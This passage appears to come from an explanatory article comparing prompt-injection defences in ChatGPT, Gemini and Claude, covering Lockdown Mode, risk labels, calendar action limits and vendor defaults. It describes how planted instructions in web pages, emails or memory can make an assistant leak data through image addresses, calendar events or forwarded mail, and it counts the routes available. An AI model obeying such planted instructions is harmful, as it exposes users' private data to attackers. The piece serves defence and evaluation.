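Some of the disabled functions can leak data just by requesting a web address. For example, a planted instruction might make an assistant display a picture whose address ends in the user's login code, which the site's owner can then read in the server's log. When ChatGPT is limited to cached pages, it reads copies that OpenAI already holds, so no request reaches the site. Paul's attack on Claude would have failed under this limit, because he needed to see which pages Claude opened.

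Connected apps are harder to restrict, because many people use ChatGPT mainly for the data in them. *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that in June, personal accounts in this mode could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had copied in advance, but not live connectors or any write actions. OpenAI now says, more vaguely, that the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", and doesn't list which mail and calendar functions remain. Users who turn it on may have to test whether ChatGPT can still tell them what is on their calendar.

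In workspaces run by an employer or school, administrators choose the apps and actions. Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app there, and OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who could see its effects. It rates these as high risk:

- any action in an app the organization doesn't trust
- write actions in a trusted app if a malicious outsider might see the result

OpenAI assigns medium risk to reading from trusted apps, searching data indexed in advance, and making changes that only trusted people can see. It has no low-risk category because even a read-only app may supply the data an attacker wants to steal through another app.

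Sending email is high-risk if the assistant can choose any recipient. Calendar events are harder to classify. A new event exposes nothing if only the employee can see the calendar, but it could expose a private meeting if the whole company can see it, as happened in Miggo's attack on Gemini. An administrator who enables event creation for 500 people probably doesn't know how each of them shares their calendar. Leaving event creation off is safer for anyone in Lockdown Mode.

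### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

The mode doesn't stop the model from reading planted instructions. OpenAI says an instruction in a cached web page or an uploaded file, for example, could still make an answer wrong. Similarly, if ChatGPT can read an attacker's email, the email could still make it describe a fake invoice as urgent.

OpenAI has also become more careful about what it promises. In February, it described Lockdown Mode as "deterministically preventing" outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, as quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). OpenAI now says "limiting" instead, and warns that data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The current wording is fair, because the mode blocks some functions outright but leaves others available for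 useful work.

Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but can be risky. Suppose ChatGPT reads an attacker's email while the mode is on, and the user then turns it off in that chat to run a live web search. The email is still in the conversation, and ChatGPT can now send data out. Starting a new chat for the search would be safer.

Even a new chat may not remove the text completely, because Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory. If ChatGPT saved something from the planted email as a fact about the user, it could use that in a later, unrestricted chat. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this against Lockdown Mode, but the researchers who attacked Gemini in 2025 listed memory as a separate target for the same reason.

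The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT has to restrict Codex separately.

### Elevated Risk labels

In the February announcement, OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. The labels warn users that a feature carries risks the industry's defenses don't yet fully address, but users can still choose to use it.

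OpenAI's example is the setting that gives Codex internet access. A developer who wants Codex to look up documentation sees the label beside the switch, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that defenses have reduced the risk enough for general use.

OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* identifies prompt injection as the most common risk behind the warning. It also states that labeled features fall outside OpenAI's standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. Users could easily overlook this condition and not realize that turning on a labeled feature means accepting weaker contractual promises as well as a higher risk.

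A label of this kind describes one feature at a time, but the danger of web access depends on what else the user has connected. An assistant that can browse has much more to leak if it is connected to two mailboxes than if it has no private data. A more useful warning would mention the accounts already connected.

### What Gemini can't do to a calendar

Gemini gained access to secondary and shared calendars in January 2026, but Li noted that it still couldn't invite people to events, or add or change the location or description of an existing event. Google lists the same limits on its help page.

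These limits close some routes for stolen data, but similar ones remain.

| Calendar action | Can Gemini do it in a chat? | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invite someone to an event | No | Data sent straight to the attacker's address |
| Change an existing event's description | No | Long text shown to the event's guests |
| Create an event with a description | Yes | Long text shown to anyone who can view the calendar |
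| Rename an existing event | Yes | Short text shown to the event's guests |
| Move or cancel an event | Yes | Missed meetings, and misleading emails to guests |

The ban on invitations matters most, because an invitation can go to any address. With invitations banned, an attacker must already be able to see the calendar or be a guest at one of its events. The ban on editing descriptions helps much less, since a new event can have a description, and a login code or the name of a takeover target fits easily into a title.

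Users can undo most of these changes from the confirmation Gemini shows. But they can't recall any email guests receive when an event changes, and Gemini can't undo an event it created while Gemini Live, its voice mode, was running in the background.

The route count roughly measures how much the limits help. Google says Gemini's chat can find and summarize Gmail messages, but doesn't list sending them. If nobody else can see the user's main calendar and its events have no guests, creating an event there exposes nothing either, so there are 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 routes. If colleagues can read the calendar, there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the main calendar is private but the user adds a shared family calendar, there are 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, compared with 27 for an assistant that can also send email and invitations.

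All nine lead to the family calendar, where only relatives would see the stolen data. The count excludes web links and any other apps Gemini can use, so theft might still be possible even if the count were zero.

These limits look more like unfinished features than deliberate defenses, so they may not last. Google hasn't given security as a reason for them. It says on its help page that Gemini can't edit some details "for now". When Google (2024) added calendar functions to Gemini inside Gmail, it listed adding guests among the things Gemini couldn't do "at this time" and promised an update when the missing features arrived.

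### How Gemini's Tasks reopens the routes

Google has already made a way around some of these limits. In May 2026 it launched Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background, for US subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* listed functions that Gemini's chat lacked, including changing an event's location, answering invitations, and replying to or forwarding email. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the agent, now called Tasks, was free in six countries.

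A user switches from one set of limits to the other by changing from "Chat" to "Tasks" in the Gemini app. For the person with a private calendar and no guests, the ability to forward email alone raises the number of routes from 0 to 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. An attacker who can get an email forwarded to any address has little need for a calendar invitation.

Tasks can also start without the user. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes schedules that run when an email matches a Gmail filter, such as one for requests from the user's manager. A filter that accepts only the manager's address is much safer than one that accepts every email, though it wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the manager's account.

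Gemini Spark keeps its outward actions, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending messages and modifying data. Google also warns that a planted instruction could cause the agent to send a user's emails to an outside service without the user's knowledge, and that users who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended. Google calls active supervision the most important protection, but users can't easily supervise a task that runs overnight.

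### How vendors' defaults compare

Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* says that connections to Gmail, Calendar and other apps are off by default. Once a user turns them on, Google relies on several overlapping defenses. In 2025, it listed reminders to the model and security notices for users, in addition to the filters, link checks and confirmations already mentioned. Google has since written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

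By November 2026, Google had added more checks on the agent's actions. Before Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected app, a separate agent compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the proposed action. It is meant to pause before a high-impact action even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool. Because this agent has to judge what counts as high-impact, it is closer to a filter than a fixed block. The rules on which web addresses Gemini can contact are fixed and apply even if the user hasn't turned on a special mode.

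Claude can't send email or manage events through Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector until an organization's administrators enable those actions. FIDES, developed by Microsoft's researchers, instead leaves the sending tool in place and blocks only messages to people who aren't allowed to read the data.

| Product | Default | Blocked actions | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, personal account | Off | Live web access, downloads, agent mode, and app actions that conflict with the mode | Current search results, deep research and some app functions |
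| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, managed workspace | Off until an administrator assigns it | The same general features, plus any app actions the administrator leaves out | Depends on the administrator |
| Gemini chat with Google Calendar | Limits always apply | Inviting people, and changing an existing event's location or description | Users make these changes by hand |
| Gemini Tasks | App connections off | No general block on sending email, but confirmation before certain actions | Some interruptions |
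| Claude with Microsoft 365 | Write actions off until an administrator enables them | Sending email and managing events | Claude can only search and read |

The same company can also set different limits in different products. The Gemini app searches all of a user's calendars, while Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* says that Gemini in Gmail can give information only about events on the primary calendar. A family calendar can therefore influence the Gemini app, but Gemini in Gmail can't reach it.

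### Optional protection or safe defaults

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users" and is intended for a small group of security-conscious people, such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations. It argues that strict blocks remove features people want, that most people are unlikely to be targets, and that some will knowingly accept the risk. The small number of confirmed victims of prompt injection supports this argument, as does the loss of deep research and current search results, which few people would accept to prevent an attack they may never face.

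The opposing argument is that few users change default settings. Nassi and colleagues assumed that most users never change the default for calendar invitations, and there is little reason to expect more of them to look for a switch under "Advanced security". Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include fail-safe defaults, which means denying access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. Meta's Rule of Two similarly applies to every agent, whoever the user is.

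The Context's *OpenAI Ships Lockdown Mode* (2026) argues that by offering the mode, OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's normal settings aren't safe enough for high-risk users. That is true but a minor criticism, because a product can be safe enough for most people and not for a dissident. A bigger problem is that people have to realize they are at risk. An accounts clerk who pays suppliers is an obvious target for fraud, but probably wouldn't think to turn on a mode described as for executives and security teams.

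Making the whole mode a default might not protect many more targets. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are targets, and 20% of them turn on an optional mode, leaving 800 unprotected. If the mode were on by default and 70% of targets switched it off to get their features back, 700 would be unprotected. If only 10% switched it off, 100 would be. The case for a strict default therefore depends heavily on how much people miss the features it removes.

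OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use Lockdown Mode, how many turn it off for individual chats or how many requests fail because of it. Google has published no such figures for Gemini's calendar limits either. The closest evidence is from tests by Palumbo and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's task completion fell by about ten percentage points when it had only the tools each request seemed to need. That defense chose tools for each request, so a mode that removes the same tools from every request would probably lower completion by more.

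Vendors can apply some restrictions without imposing the full restricted mode. Fixed rules on web addresses inconvenience most users very little, and Google already applies them to everyone. For email and calendars, a sensible next default would be to block outgoing emails and invitations in any task that an incoming message starts, unless the user has named the recipients in advance. Users could still ask the assistant to send an email while they are there to check it, but a stranger's message that arrived while they were away couldn't make it write to an address they hadn't chosen.
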